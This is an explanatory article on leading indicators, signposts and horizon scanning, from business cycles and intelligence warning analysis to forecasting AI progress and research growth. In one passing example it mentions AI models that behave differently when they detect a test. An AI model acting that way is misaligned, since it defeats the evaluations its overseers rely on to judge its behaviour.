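# Leading indicators, signposts and horizon scanning for AI developments

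## What are leading indicators, signposts and horizon scanning?

Leading indicators, signposts and horizon scanning are methods for noticing change early enough to act on it. A leading indicator is an observable quantity or event that tends to change or occur before the development of interest. A signpost is an event or threshold, named in advance, that would show which of several futures is unfolding or that a plan's assumption is failing. Horizon scanning is a systematic search for early signs of developments that no one is tracking yet. Economists, military planners and government foresight units have used such methods for decades. Researchers and officials now apply them to artificial intelligence (AI) because they want to know how fast capabilities will grow, what risks will come with them, and whether AI will soon transform the economy or society.

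Developers make an AI model by training it, a process in which computers work through enormous quantities of data and adjust the model's internal numbers, often billions of them, until its outputs improve. Compute is the computing capacity, or the number of operations, used to train or run a model. Frontier models are the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which lets researchers compare models with one another and sometimes with people.

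### Leading, coincident and lagging indicators

The terms "leading" and "lagging" come from the study of business cycles. According to the encyclopedia entry *Lagging, Leading, And Coincident Indicators*, leading indicators generally turn before the economy reaches a peak or a trough, coincident indicators turn at about the same time, and lagging indicators turn after a recession or recovery has begun. The Conference Board, an American business-membership organisation, publishes an index of each kind. Its *Leading Economic Index (LEI) for the US Fell in March* (2025) lists ten components of the leading index, including building permits for new housing and first claims for unemployment insurance. Permits are a leading indicator because a builder needs one before hiring anybody or pouring concrete. Payroll employment and industrial production are coincident indicators. The average length of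 unemployment is a lagging indicator because it usually keeps rising for a while after a recovery starts. In March 2025 the leading index fell by 0.7% while the coincident index rose by 0.1%, which is roughly the pattern one would expect before a slowdown.

For AI, spending on data centres and specialised chips is a leading indicator of capability, since a company has to acquire the compute before it can train a larger model. More compute does not guarantee more capability, however, so spending can rise without capability following. Scores on a well-made test are a roughly coincident indicator, and national productivity statistics are a lagging one.

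Whether a measure leads or lags depends on the event it is compared with. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a review for the research organisation RAND drafted mostly by language models and checked by its authors, separates three stages. First a capability exists, probably inside the company that developed the system. Then it comes into wide use in products and workplaces, and later its effects on productivity, labour markets or security become measurable. A test score that coincides with the first stage is a leading indicator of the third, but how far ahead it runs is uncertain. Productivity gains across American manufacturing came two to four decades after factories adopted electricity. ChatGPT had 100 million users within two months of its launch, but that figure measures adoption rather than economic effects.

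### Signposts and triggers

Unlike a leading indicator, which can be followed without any plan, a signpost belongs to a plan or a written set of scenarios. In *Assumption-Based Planning*, a book on a method with military origins, Dewar picks out the assumptions in a plan that are both "load-bearing" (the plan fails without them) and vulnerable. Dewar's example is a romantic dinner on a restaurant patio, which depends on warm, dry weather that nobody can guarantee. A forecast that morning of evening rain is a signpost, because it shows that the assumption may fail while there is still time to move indoors.

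A trigger is the specific value of a signpost at which the planner has decided to take a particular action. For example, someone watching the forecast might decide to book a table inside if the nine o'clock forecast gives more than a 40% chance of rain.

Sarma and colleagues offer two signposts for people whose plans assume slow AI progress. They should revise those plans if AI systems can complete software engineering projects of several weeks on their own, or if AI systems substantially automate more than half of AI research. AI research automation means using AI systems to do parts of the work of developing AI. The second signpost matters because this automation could speed up all later AI development. If a government decided in advance to double the staff of its AI testing body once the automated share of AI research passed 50%, it would have a trigger as well as a signpost. It is hard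 for planners to decide how much to commit in advance, and Sarma and colleagues are wary of automatic responses.

### Watching for a listed event and searching for an unlisted one

Indicators, signposts and triggers are like smoke alarms: someone has already thought of the event, described it, and decided where to look for it. Horizon scanning is more like walking through the house once a year looking for anything odd. The householder may find a damp patch on the ceiling that no alarm in the house could have detected. The patch might be a leaking pipe or an old stain, so it is a weak signal, meaning an early, ambiguous piece of evidence of a possible change.

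The management scholar Igor Ansoff brought weak signals into business planning after the oil crisis of the 1970s. Ansoff (1975) recounts in *Managing Strategic Surprise by Response to Weak Signals* that most of the firms surprised by the crisis had modern forecasting and planning systems, even though observers had blamed earlier corporate surprises on the lack of them. A forecast can be excellent for the quantities its builders chose to model and still give no warning of an embargo that nobody considered.

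The Government Office for Science's *A brief guide to Futures thinking and foresight*, written for British civil servants, defines horizon scanning as a systematic examination of information to identify threats, risks, emerging issues and opportunities beyond the current parliamentary term. It describes weak signals as background noise at first, which may become part of a significant pattern once someone connects them with other information. *Futures and foresight*, from the public-sector innovation observatory (OPSI) of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, treats scanning as the foundation of all strategic foresight. The practice is widespread, and the OECD's *Building capacity in technology horizon scanning* draws on 129 international exercises between 2020 and 2025. Weak signals are ambiguous by definition, and the same paper names interpreting early signals as one of the difficulties.

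In AI, an example of watching is checking every month whether any model has passed a particular test of hacking skill. Searching includes reading incident reports and developers' forums for behaviour that nobody has written a test for. Such a search in late January 2026 would have turned up Moltbook, a social network with more than a million AI agents (models that carry out many steps on their own) as its members. It was worth recording as a possible early sign of machines organising among themselves, but it was not strong evidence of that. Sarma and colleagues relate that security researchers soon found exposed databases and activity that people had largely directed.

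### When an observation should change a forecast

Whether a sign comes from a list or a search, its strength as evidence depends on how much more probable it is under one hypothesis than under another. *Psychology of Intelligence Analysis* (Heuer, 1999), a book the CIA published for its analysts, gives the example of a fever. A high temperature is good evidence that a patient is ill, but it does little to identify the illness because so many illnesses cause one. Heuer observes that analysts often find that most of the evidence for their favourite hypothesis fits the other hypotheses just as well.

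Heuer's worked example uses invented evidence on a real question from 1993, whether Iraq would retaliate after the United States bombed its intelligence headquarters. A public statement by Saddam Hussein doesn't help answer it, since he might promise restraint and then attack, or threaten an attack and do nothing. Longer or more frequent radio broadcasts to Iraqi agents are useful evidence because they are more likely if Iraq is planning something. For each item of evidence, the analyst asks how likely they would be to see it if a given hypothesis were true.

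The likelihood ratio puts the answer into a number. It is the probability of the observation under one hypothesis divided by its probability under another. The rule for using it follows from Bayes's theorem:

odds after the observation = odds before the observation × likelihood ratio

Suppose an analyst gives a 30% chance to fast AI progress over the next few years and 70% to slow progress, so the odds of fast progress are 3 to 7. The analyst also puts the chance that a model will complete a several-week software project unaided within a year at 60% if progress is fast and 15% if it is slow. The likelihood ratio is 60/15, or 4. If a model completes such a project in that time, the odds become 3 × 4 to 7, or 12 to 7, and the probability of fast progress rises to 12/(12 + 7), or about 63%. That still leaves considerable doubt. Getting from 30% to 90% would take a likelihood ratio of 21.

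Suppose the news is a new record on a well-known benchmark. Developers release new models often and advertise the tests on which they do best, so a record is almost certain under either hypothesis. If the analyst would have given it 95% under both, the ratio is 1, the odds are still 3 to 7, and the forecast should stay at 30%, however impressive the announcement is. MMLU, a test of knowledge across 57 subjects, shows how a benchmark can become uninformative. GPT-3 scored about 43% on it in 2020 and GPT-4 scored 86.4% in 2023, after which many frontier models scored in the high 80s. Researchers call it benchmark saturation when scores are so high that the test no longer distinguishes between models. A more exact description of the event can still provide some evidence. For example, "90% on a new and harder test, two years before slow progress would have allowed it" fits only one of the hypotheses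 well.

The absence of an expected event is also evidence. The probability that the year passes without a model completing such a project is 40% under fast progress and 85% under slow progress, so if that happens, the analyst's estimate of fast progress should fall from 30% to about 17%. Heuer recommends asking of every hypothesis what one should be seeing if it were true, and then why one is not seeing it. People who update on striking demonstrations but ignore uneventful months will drift towards expecting fast progress whatever happens. The two possible revised estimates, 63% and 17%, must average to the original 30% when weighted by their probabilities, so someone who is sure that next year's news will raise their estimate should raise it now.

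The inputs to this calculation are mostly judgement, because nobody has a long run of comparable AI transitions from which to count frequencies. If the true ratio in the example could be anything from 2 to 8, the answer could be anything from 46% to 77%. The starting figure matters just as much. Where the base rate (how often the event occurs in a comparable period) is very low, even a good sign will produce mostly false alarms. The ratios of several signs can be multiplied only if the signs are independent. Two independent signs with a ratio of 4 each would take the analyst from 30% to 87%, but if the two signs are the same model's scores on two similar coding tests, the second adds very little to the first.

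### Lead time

Lead time is the interval between when a sign becomes observable and the event it warns of. The Conference Board says its index leads turning points in the business cycle by about seven months, but not all of that time is usable. The index is published with a delay, and the figure for March 2025 came out on 21 April. The Board's rule for recognising an approaching recession also uses six months of data. It requires the index to be falling at an annualised rate of more than 4.2%, with widespread weakness among its components. If the decline is gradual, some of the seven months may therefore pass before the rule gives a signal, and people then need time to respond.

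A sign can be conclusive and still be useless because it comes too late, like rain that is already falling on the dinner plates. If most office workers had lost their jobs to AI systems, the likelihood ratio in favour of "AI is transforming the labour market" would be enormous. But Sarma and colleagues point out that better unemployment insurance, retraining capacity and portable benefits take years of legislative and administrative work. A government that waited for proof would start building them when people already needed them. An ambiguous sign with a ratio of 3 that gave five years' notice could easily be more useful to that government than one with a ratio of 1,000 that gave none.

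Different responses need different amounts of warning. A model that could help someone design a dangerous pathogen is a concern from the day it exists, so its public release is a late sign for security purposes. The same release might still leave a labour ministry plenty of time to respond.

### What counts as transformative AI

Many people who follow these indicators want to know whether "transformative AI" is near, but the term has several meanings. In 2016, Holden Karnofsky of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy defined it as AI that brings about a transition at least as significant as the agricultural or industrial revolution. *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence* (Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone, 2019) compares this with three later definitions and judges all four ambiguous. One of these, from Michael Horowitz in 2018, covers any AI that goes beyond a narrow task but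 falls short of superintelligence. Today's frontier models seem to meet that definition already, which would leave nothing to watch for.

Others have tried to define transformative AI more exactly. *Forecasting Transformative AI* (2019), an expert survey, uses the term for AI that transforms society by replacing people in at least half of economically useful work. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) sets a threshold somewhat above artificial general intelligence (AGI, usually AI that matches or surpasses people across a wide range of cognitive tasks), since it requires transformative AI to be widely applicable in the economy as well. Some forecasters use a tenfold acceleration of economic growth as the criterion.

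Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone themselves propose three levels, all of which involve change that is practically irreversible:

- Narrowly transformative AI changes one domain, as nuclear weapons changed warfare.
- Transformative AI changes most important aspects of life, as electricity did, and a pervasive rise in productivity is a key indicator of it.
- Radically transformative AI changes society on the scale of the agricultural or industrial revolution.

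What to measure depends on which of these meanings is used. The 50% definition requires tracking the share of paid work that AI systems do in place of people, and the growth definition requires tracking output. Neither measure would capture a narrow transformation of warfare or surveillance, which might not show up in economic statistics. The choice of definition also shifts forecasts by decades. Sarma and colleagues cite a 2023 survey in which AI researchers gave very different median dates for two similar-sounding targets: 2047 for machines that outperform people at every task, and 2116 for the full automation of labour.

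Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone argue that the three levels may not arrive in order, because a sudden technical advance could have radical effects without any lesser ones to serve as warning signs. Even if they do, economic signposts may change too late, because general-purpose technologies have often raised productivity only after years of complementary invention. Anyone worried about an abrupt transition therefore needs signposts at the stage where capabilities first appear.

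## How do intelligence agencies build and use warning indicators?

Intelligence agencies have long had to watch for abrupt events that somebody was trying to hide. After Pearl Harbor, and with the Cold War beginning, the American agencies developed a method called indications and warning analysis. In about 1948, they started listing things the Soviet Union might do before going to war, according to *Anticipating Surprise* (Grabo, 2002). Cynthia Grabo was a US government intelligence analyst from 1942 to 1980 and specialised in warning for most of that time. Her book is a shortened version of a then-secret textbook she wrote for other analysts in the early 1970s.

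Grabo defines an indicator as a step that an adversary should or may take in preparing for war, such as calling up reservists. Analysts list indicators in advance. An indication is information suggesting that the adversary is taking such a step now. Almost anything can be an indication, including a photograph, a rumour or a cancelled diplomatic trip.

### From a hypothesis to a list of signs

Frank Denny, who directed the US National Indications Center in the early 1960s, set out the logic in a manuscript that Grabo quotes. Before an enemy attacks, it decides to attack, makes a plan, and begins to carry it out. Analysts see scattered pieces of the third stage, from which they try to reconstruct the plan and then infer the decision.

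Intelligence agencies need hypotheses before they can list indicators. Suppose a country is moving forces towards a neighbour's border. Its leaders may intend to invade, frighten the neighbour into concessions, defend themselves, or only hold an exercise. The analyst works out which preparations each possibility would require. An invader must at least supply its troops, move or alert them, and issue the order to attack. Grabo fills in the rest of the list from logic and long precedent, the country's military doctrine, and its behaviour in a recent crisis. Recent crises are rare, but she thinks theory cannot replace them as evidence.

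The analyst then breaks each preparation into signs specific enough to observe. "Mobilisation" may become a dozen separate signs. To find the most informative ones, Grabo asks how often each has appeared in peacetime, including in crises that ended without war. Countries move troops every year, but they almost never mobilise nationally or give field commanders authority over nuclear weapons unless they expect to fight.

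Someone also has to look for the indicators, but practice fell well short of theory. Grabo admits that field staff often kept the indicator list in a safe, if they had received it at all. They needed instructions about which places to check. Analysts also need to know where field staff looked. A cable reading "troop movements, negative" means little if its sender has not been near a barracks, because not seeing something is evidence of its absence only if there was a good chance of seeing it.

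Analysts review the indicators daily or weekly and usually find nothing. Grabo's favourite tool for these reviews is a chronology, in which the analyst lists every unusual event by the date it happened rather than the date it was reported. This helps the analyst notice events that may follow from the same decision. For example, a change in propaganda and a secret military call-up may look unrelated because reports of them arrived three weeks apart, even though both happened on the same day.

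The CIA's *A Tradecraft Primer*, a manual for analysts, describes a general version of this method, called "indicators or signposts of change". The analyst writes a separate list of expected events for each hypothesis and reviews the lists regularly. The primer's techniques are meant to counter fixed mind-sets as well as incomplete information, and writing the lists in advance makes it harder to reinterpret each new event to suit a favourite theory.

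### Capability and intention

According to an old military rule, intelligence should estimate an enemy's capabilities, not its intentions. Grabo accepts this for field commanders, who should prepare for anything the enemy can do, but governments want to know what will happen. She also doubts that capabilities are easier to measure than intentions. In the 1950s the United States considerably overestimated Soviet missile forces. During the Vietnam War, analysts had little doubt that North Vietnam intended to supply its troops in the South, but they struggled to estimate how much was getting through.

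Grabo's main argument is that capability is itself evidence of intention. Calling up half a million reservists is expensive and disruptive, and a government that only wants to bluff can do so more cheaply. This evidence can still mislead, since the Soviet Union built up its forces along the Chinese border for years without launching a war. Grabo thinks the lack of hurry distinguished that buildup from the one before the invasion of Czechoslovakia.

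She suggests five questions for getting from capability to intention:

1. Are the leaders committed to the objective?
2. Could force achieve it, at least in part?
3. Are their forces strong enough, or becoming so?
4. Have the other options run out?
5. Is the risk tolerable?

If every answer is yes, an attack is likely, and each no makes it less likely. Grabo answers yes to all five questions for the Soviet Union and Czechoslovakia in 1968, and does the same with slightly less certainty for Israel in 1967. For the Soviet Union and China in 1969, she gives a firm yes only to the first question.

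These answers came from someone who knew how each crisis had ended. Egypt's attack on Israel in 1973 shows how much harder the questions are to answer beforehand. Israeli analysts thought Egypt was too weak to win and would run a high risk by attacking, so they would have answered no to the third and fifth questions. They were largely right about the military balance, but they missed that President Sadat expected to gain politically even if his army lost.

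### Why a completed list is not a warning

Grabo writes that ticking off items on an indicator list "has never produced warning, and it never will". She compares compiling facts to presenting testimony in a courtroom, where jurors sometimes reject a well-documented case or accept one based on a few facts. Even a major crisis may involve only a small fraction of the steps on a long list, and agencies will observe only some of those. So there is no natural number of ticks at which to raise the alarm, and someone has to judge what the whole pattern means.

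That judgment must then reach a person who can act on it. In mid-November 1950 an American interagency committee gave what Grabo considers a substantial warning that China was likely to intervene in Korea on a large scale. US and allied forces kept advancing, and the Chinese offensive hit them about ten days later. She counts this as a failure of warning because nobody acted on the judgment. She also objects to the stock phrase that new deployments would let an enemy attack "if he should decide to do so", because large deployments follow from decisions and the phrase reassures readers that the important decision is still to come.

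If warning is a judgment, though, it is difficult to audit, because, as Grabo says, nobody can confirm or refute a warning until it is too late. She reports that the most accurate judgments in crises have often come from a minority of analysts, but she does not count the minorities who were wrong. Without that count, an official has little basis for deciding whether to believe a confident dissenter.

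### Cuba in 1962 and Czechoslovakia in 1968

Early in 1962 American analysts noticed Soviet behaviour that they could not explain, and it took them months to connect it with Cuba. The analysts studying the Soviet Union and Berlin worked largely apart from those studying Latin America. Meanwhile the Soviet Union sent thousands of combat troops and the equipment for whole missile regiments to Cuba, and not even a rumour of the movement reached the West from Soviet territory. Analysts could see only the ships at sea and some of what arrived on the island. The United States discovered the strategic missiles on 15 October.

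Grabo blames much of the delay on the divided research. She does not think her five questions would have predicted the deployment, because the risk to the Soviet Union was extremely high and she can explain the decision only as a gross miscalculation. Analysts who assume that the other side will act sensibly are likely to miss serious mistakes like this one. By and large, the experts on the Soviet Union were the least willing to believe it would put missiles in Cuba.

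Analysts had plenty of evidence before the 1968 invasion of Czechoslovakia. The Soviet army mobilised some of the eventual invasion units and moved them to the border on 7 and 8 May, then kept them ready for more than three months. By mid-July, analysts disagreed about what the troop movements meant. Some believed that an invasion would do too much damage to Soviet relations with the United States and with Western communist parties, so they were inclined to see the movements as pressure. Others believed that Moscow could not tolerate losing Czechoslovakia, and saw them as preparation for an invasion. More reports of troop movements could not easily settle this disagreement, because it was about what Soviet leaders cared about most.

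By about 1 August the deployments looked complete. Then the two governments reached a shaky political agreement, and American analysts began to put less emphasis on the Soviet ability to invade, although the troops had stayed in place and supplies were still moving. The invasion began shortly before midnight on 20 August.

Grabo thinks the agencies already had enough evidence to judge an invasion probable and were waiting for something more definite. They were unlikely to get it, because the last steps before an attack, such as issuing ammunition and final orders, are among the easiest to conceal. Planned dates are also unreliable. Grabo cites Barton Whaley's study of 162 operations with a planned starting date, of which about 44% began late and 5% early. An attack that does not come on the expected day may therefore only be delayed.

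After the invasion, some of the people it had surprised most became the most worried that Romania would be next, although there was almost no sign of a troop buildup on the Romanian border. Missing one event had made them willing to expect another on much weaker evidence.

Both accounts come from a participant who believed in the method and knew the outcomes. To measure how well a military buildup predicts an attack, one would also need a list of all the buildups that did not lead to one.

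### Dropping signs that fit every scenario

Training slides from Pherson Associates, a company founded by former CIA officer Randolph Pherson, define an indicator more strictly than Grabo does. In the slides, *IALEIA Webinar Indicators Presentation* (2012), an indicator of X is a set of observable conditions, facts or events that would be very unlikely to occur together without X. Each sign may be ordinary by itself.

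Pherson and Richards Heuer, whose work on weighing evidence the previous section described, devised a way to check a draft list against this standard by applying the likelihood ratio before any of the signs have appeared. The analyst rates how likely each sign is under every scenario, including those it was not written for, and drops any sign that is about equally likely in all of them.

The table below applies the test to three scenarios for AI over the next two years: progress stalls, progress continues at a steady rate with people directing the research, or AI systems take over most AI research and progress accelerates. The percentages are invented. Each is the chance of seeing the sign within two years if that scenario is true.

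| Sign | Stall | Steady progress | Automated research | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A model sets a record on a well-known benchmark | 90% | 95% | 95% | Drop |
| A leading developer abandons a large, half-built data centre | 50% | 15% | 5% | Keep, as a sign of a stall |
| An AI system completes a research project of several weeks unaided, and outsiders reproduce the result | 10% | 60% | 90% | Keep, as a sign against a stall |
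| The compute needed to reach a given test score falls twice as fast as before, with no growth in research staff | 2% | 10% | 60% | Keep, as a sign of automated research |

Suppose the analyst starts with probabilities of 30% for a stall, 50% for steady progress and 20% for automated research. A benchmark record changes these by at most about one percentage point. The unaided research project changes them to about 6%, 59% and 35%, which makes a stall much less likely but does much less to distinguish between the other two scenarios. If the fourth sign also appears, and is independent of the third within each scenario, the probability of automated research rises to about 78%.

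The independence assumption is doubtful here, because a developer whose AI systems can carry out long projects is also more likely to find ways of saving compute. A larger problem is that the test compares signs only across the scenarios already written down. If a fourth scenario happens instead, such as rapid progress that a government halts, the analyst may have discarded the sign that would have revealed it.

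A sign can pass this test and still arrive too late or be impossible to observe. Proactive Worldwide (2019), a consultancy, therefore also ranks signs by observability and timeliness. It gives its lowest timeliness grade to information that becomes available less than a week before the event or during it. The fourth sign in the table might rank low on both, since outsiders would need figures that a developer may keep private.

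### How good is the evidence that these techniques work?

Structured techniques are a standard part of analysts' training. The US Defense Intelligence Agency's *A Tradecraft Primer* (2008) describes them as the basis of the agency's foundation courses. But a RAND review, which looked at only a limited sample of reports, found that the agencies had made little effort to assess whether the techniques improve analysis. RAND suggested regular in-depth reviews of how often analysts use the techniques, whether the resulting reports meet official quality standards, and which techniques help most. Such reviews would be useful, though a report can meet every quality standard and still make a wrong prediction.

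A note in Grabo's book describes a more direct test. In 2000 Robert Folker had intelligence analysts work through two well-documented international scenarios, and the results indicated that analysts familiar with structured comparison of hypotheses had an advantage. Two scenarios are a small basis for a general claim. They also came with the relevant evidence already gathered, whereas analysts in a real crisis have too many reports and too little time to read them.

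The case for writing indicators down rests mostly on reasoning and professional experience. It is still fairly strong, because a dated list lets other people see what the analyst expected and check it later. But it does not support a claim that analysts who use such lists are more accurate by any particular amount.

### From armies to technologies

Denny's chain, from a decision to a plan to visible preparations, applies partly to AI. A company that wants to train a much larger model must decide to do so, raise the money, order chips and secure electricity, and outsiders can watch for these steps much as analysts once watched for ammunition trains. But the company does not decide what the finished model will be able to do. It may hope for an ability that never appears, or discover one that nobody on its staff had planned. If an ability is unplanned, there is no intention to uncover, so even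 an informant in the boardroom could not warn of it in advance.

Precedent is also less helpful for AI than for war. CIA's *Anticipating Strategic-Level Surprise* (2013) advises analysts to prepare for sudden hostile action by learning the strategic patterns associated with it. States have attacked one another often enough for such patterns to exist, but there are few past cases of machines acquiring a general ability for the first time. The study also names obstacles that apply to technology as much as to war, such as fixed mind-sets and a reluctance to warn for fear of raising a false alarm. It recommends its methods as a supplement to subject expertise and says they work best when used by teams.

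Among the surprise attacks Whaley examined, the victim misjudged the place in 72% of cases, the time in 66% and the attacker's strength in 57%. The form of the attack, such as a new weapon, surprised the victim in only 25%. (An attack could surprise in several ways at once.) Military surprises were thus mostly about the details of a familiar kind of event. This suggests another difference, since the form of a new technology may be the hardest thing to foresee.

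A technology can surprise people through its emergence, timing, application, diffusion or later effects. Indicator lists work best for application and diffusion, where people put a known technology to a new use or acquire it sooner than expected, as the Chinese company DeepSeek did with advanced language models. Someone who wants to use AI for large-scale hacking, for example, still has to obtain a capable system, test it and choose targets, and analysts can list each of those steps as an indicator. Timing is harder to anticipate. Analysts can follow progress towards an ability they expect, but they should be at least as cautious about predicting when it will arrive as Grabo was about predicting when attacks would come. Later effects depend on how millions of people respond to the technology, so no single actor's preparations will reveal them.

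The indicator method is least suited to emergent abilities, because nobody can reason backwards from an ability they have not imagined. Grabo's chronology is probably the most useful thing to borrow here. She included events that fitted no heading, reasoning that every crisis is made up of anomalies, even though most anomalies do not lead to one. An AI analyst could likewise record test results and incident reports that nobody can yet explain.

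## How can a new development be noticed before anyone knows to look for it?

Two kinds of search can find developments that no indicator list includes. Foresight units ask groups of people to read outside their usual sources and report what surprises them. Research analysts run software over millions of scientific papers to find topics that are starting to grow, though the software detects growth much better than novelty.

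### Responding before a signal is clear

According to Ansoff, a firm learns about a threat in stages. At first managers only sense that something may be coming. Later they learn where it will come from, then what form it will take, then how they could respond, and finally what the response would achieve. Ordinary planning requires most of this information, and a firm that waits for it may have no time left to act.

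Ansoff's solution was a graduated response, in which the firm does as much as its current knowledge justifies. When it has only a vague sense of threat, it can watch its surroundings more closely and examine its own weak points. Once it knows roughly where the threat will come from, it can make itself more flexible, for example by finding a second supplier. It postpones expensive and irreversible action until it knows what the threat is.

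A labour ministry that hears scattered reports of AI agents doing bookkeeping could apply the same idea. It might first ask a few accountancy firms what they are seeing. If the firms confirm the reports, the ministry could write next year's retraining budget so that officials can redirect the money quickly, and only later commit to retraining bookkeepers in particular. If they don't, it has used only the time needed for a few phone calls.

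Scanning for new developments works only if somebody can act when a signal arrives. Ansoff's *Strategic issue management* (1980) compares planning at fixed intervals with systems that respond to signals as they appear. An organisation that revises its plans every January may not act on a signal noticed in February for eleven months.

### How a government scan works

The Government Office for Science's *The Futures Toolkit* divides a scan into five steps: recruiting scanners, choosing sources, gathering items, analysing them and writing up the results. Two or three organisers start with no more than ten scanners from varied backgrounds. The sources should be outside the organisation's normal reading and include foreign-language material, specialists' blogs and other people's published scans.

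Each scanner writes up one development a week in about a page, saying what it is, how it relates to the policy area and why it seems important. Ten people produce about 60 items in six weeks. At this stage they should include things that may seem irrelevant, while the organisers check that the collection isn't nearly all about one subject, such as technology or economics. The team then groups the items under standard headings or by emerging themes, and holds a half-day workshop to place them on a grid of likelihood against impact.

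The office's template for a single item, *Horizon Scanning* (2024), includes scores from 1 to 5 for potential impact and for the certainty of the outcome. These scores are useful for sorting items, but filtering by them is risky because a weak signal will nearly always score low on certainty. A team that kept only the items with high scores on both scales would discard most of what it had set out to find.

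The US Forest Service runs its scan in-house. Its scanners search by hand, then tag what they find and store it in a database. Wintle, Kennicutt and Sutherland (2024), in *Scanning Horizons in Research, Policy and Practice*, report that a pilot began with the topic "natural resources and the environment", which proved too broad, so the service narrowed it to forests. Singapore's government has a larger programme that combines manual and automated scanning with scenario planning.

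Handing over the results is a weak point of horizon scanning. Wintle and colleagues think decision-makers are more likely to ignore a scan they did not ask for, and under the British guidance, teams should plan how they will use the findings before they start scanning. An international scan of Antarctic science had an unusually thorough hand-over. Researchers submitted about 1,000 questions, which 75 representatives cut to 80. A follow-up project then worked out what technology, transport and money the research would need.

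### How often do the flagged topics turn out to matter?

Few horizon scanners go back to check their earlier scans. The best-known exception is a group of conservation scientists led by William Sutherland, who have published an annual list of emerging issues since 2009. Typically about 25 experts each submit two to five issues anonymously, and everyone scores them for novelty, plausibility and potential impact. The organisers draw up a shortlist about twice as long as the final list and assign each issue to two or three people to investigate, usually non-specialists, because they have fewer preconceptions. After a workshop, the group scores the issues again and publishes the top 15.

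*Ten Years On* reviewed the group's original 15 topics a decade after the first scan by tracing how each had developed in the scientific literature and the news media. Five topics, including microplastic pollution and synthetic meat, appeared to have had widespread effects. Six had moderate effects, one had low effects and three had not emerged. So 11 of the 15 (73%) had become at least moderately important.

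That is encouraging, but it is hard to know how encouraging. The group was evaluating its own work, and coverage in journals and newspapers is an imperfect measure of effects on wildlife. The review also counted only the topics on the list, so it can't show how often the scans missed important issues. Most importantly, the review had no comparison group. A typical scan starts with between 50 and 125 submissions, and the panel rejects most of them. If 60% of the rejected issues also became important within ten years, the scoring would have added little.

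The three topics that never emerged cost little. *Conservation issues on the horizon* (The Applied Ecologist's Blog, 2019) gives the scan's annual budget as £9,000 and says the group often spends less. At that price, a scan can be worthwhile even if most of its topics never emerge. The article also says that the most successful issues tend to be specific, such as invasive lionfish colonising the Atlantic. For AI, "some models behave differently when they detect a test" would be a better entry than "AI may become deceptive", because a reader could look for further cases.

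### Finding research topics from citations

People can read only a tiny fraction of the scientific literature, so analysts also use software to look for patterns in which papers cite which. The simplest pattern is a citation burst, a period in which researchers cite a paper much more often than before. Suppose a paper usually receives 4 citations a month and then receives 12 in one month. If citations arrive independently, that count is about 180 times more probable if the underlying rate has tripled than if it has stayed the same. But among a million papers that still average 4 citations a month, about 900 would receive 12 or more in any given month by chance, so analysts look for a higher rate that lasts.

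A burst draws attention to one paper. To find a whole topic, the software has to link papers. Co-citation links two papers when a later paper cites both, so a paper published last week has no co-citation links. Direct citation links a paper to the ones in its own reference list, so the software can place it in a topic as soon as it appears.

*A novel approach to predicting exceptional growth in research* (Klavans, Boyack and Murdick, 2020) uses direct citation partly because co-citation produces hundreds of billions of links in a complete database, too many to process. The newer model used about one billion direct links among 43 million papers. An algorithm searched for groups of papers that cite one another much more than they cite papers outside the group, and found about 105,000. Most of these "research communities" concern a narrow problem, such as image captioning.

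### Forecasting which topics will grow

The most ambitious attempt to turn such patterns into warnings was Foresight and Understanding from Scientific Exposition (FUSE), which ran from 2011 to 2017. IARPA, the research agency of the American intelligence services, sponsored it. IARPA's *FUSE* page describes the existing way of identifying new technologies as slow, dependent on experts, and rarely validated against real events. FUSE was meant to give analysts two to five years' notice by processing papers and patents in English and Chinese.

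FUSE's main difficulty was deciding what counted as success, according to Klavans and colleagues, one of whom was its founding manager. Its researchers tried comparing the software's rankings with expert opinion, and then with how often people later used particular technical terms. In small topics, a few extra papers could look like explosive growth. Information from after the forecast date also leaked into the systems' training data, which made them look better than they were.

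The programme eventually borrowed a standard from weather forecasting. Forecasters who predict a major storm three days ahead are right about one time in three, and they miss about half of the storms that occur. The critical success index combines the two kinds of error:

index = correct warnings ÷ (correct warnings + false alarms + misses)

For every correct storm warning there are two false alarms and one miss, so the index is 1/4, or 25%. FUSE adopted 25% as its threshold for forecasting research three years ahead.

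Klavans and colleagues count a community's growth as exceptional if its share of all publications rises by more than 8% a year for three years, or about 26% in total. They measure from the community's previous peak, so that recovery from a temporary dip does not count. Their forecast is a weighted sum of four measurements, each expressed in standard deviations from the average:

- how recent the community's papers are (weight 0.473)
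- how recently its share of publications peaked (0.292)
- how many of its papers appeared in 250 leading journals (0.113)
- how far its authors have shifted towards citing newer work (0.100)

For the first of these, a paper published this year counts as 1, one from last year as 1/2 and one from four years ago as 1/5.

The formula mostly measures momentum. Among communities with at least 20 papers a year, 18% of those at their peak in 2013 went on to grow exceptionally, compared with 0.4% of those that had peaked four years earlier.

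In computing, about 5% of communities grew exceptionally between 2014 and 2017. Of the communities the forecasters selected, 43% did so, roughly eight times the rate expected from random selection. The selection included 65% of all the communities that grew exceptionally, giving an index of about 35%. Two features of the test favoured the forecasters. The number of communities selected depended on how many later grew, which a real forecaster would not know. The weights also came from forecasts for 2013 and 2014, so the 2014 test was not fully independent, although a formula with four weights is unlikely to overfit 160,000 cases.

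Eight of the top ten forecasts in computing for 2014 were correct, including those about software-defined networks and the internet of things. None of the ten was about deep neural networks, the technique behind today's frontier models. Forecasts about them may have appeared lower in the ranking, but an official who read only the top ten would have learned more about mobile phone networks than about AI.

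### What happened when the forecasts went into use

The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research centre at Georgetown University, adapted the method for its Map of Science, a public website that displays the world's research as clusters of related papers. In *AI Research Funding Portfolios and Extreme Growth*, Rahkovsky, Toney and colleagues (2021) merged four databases, one of them Chinese, and sorted 105 million documents into about 127,000 clusters. They then tested the forecasts on three past periods between 2014 and 2019. The average index was 17% for all clusters and 19% for AI clusters, both below the FUSE threshold. For AI it ranged from 8% to 43%, mainly because the clustering algorithm is partly random and drew the boundaries of the AI topics differently on each run.

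Results in use were worse. *Predicting Areas of Extreme Growth with the Map of Science*, from CSET's Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO), reports that only about 10% of the clusters flagged for extreme growth went on to achieve it. Whether that is better than chance depends on the base rate. If 3% or 4% of all clusters grow that fast, the flagged clusters did so at about three times the random rate. In ETO's more recent training data, the share is just under 9%, which would leave the forecast with almost no advantage over chance.

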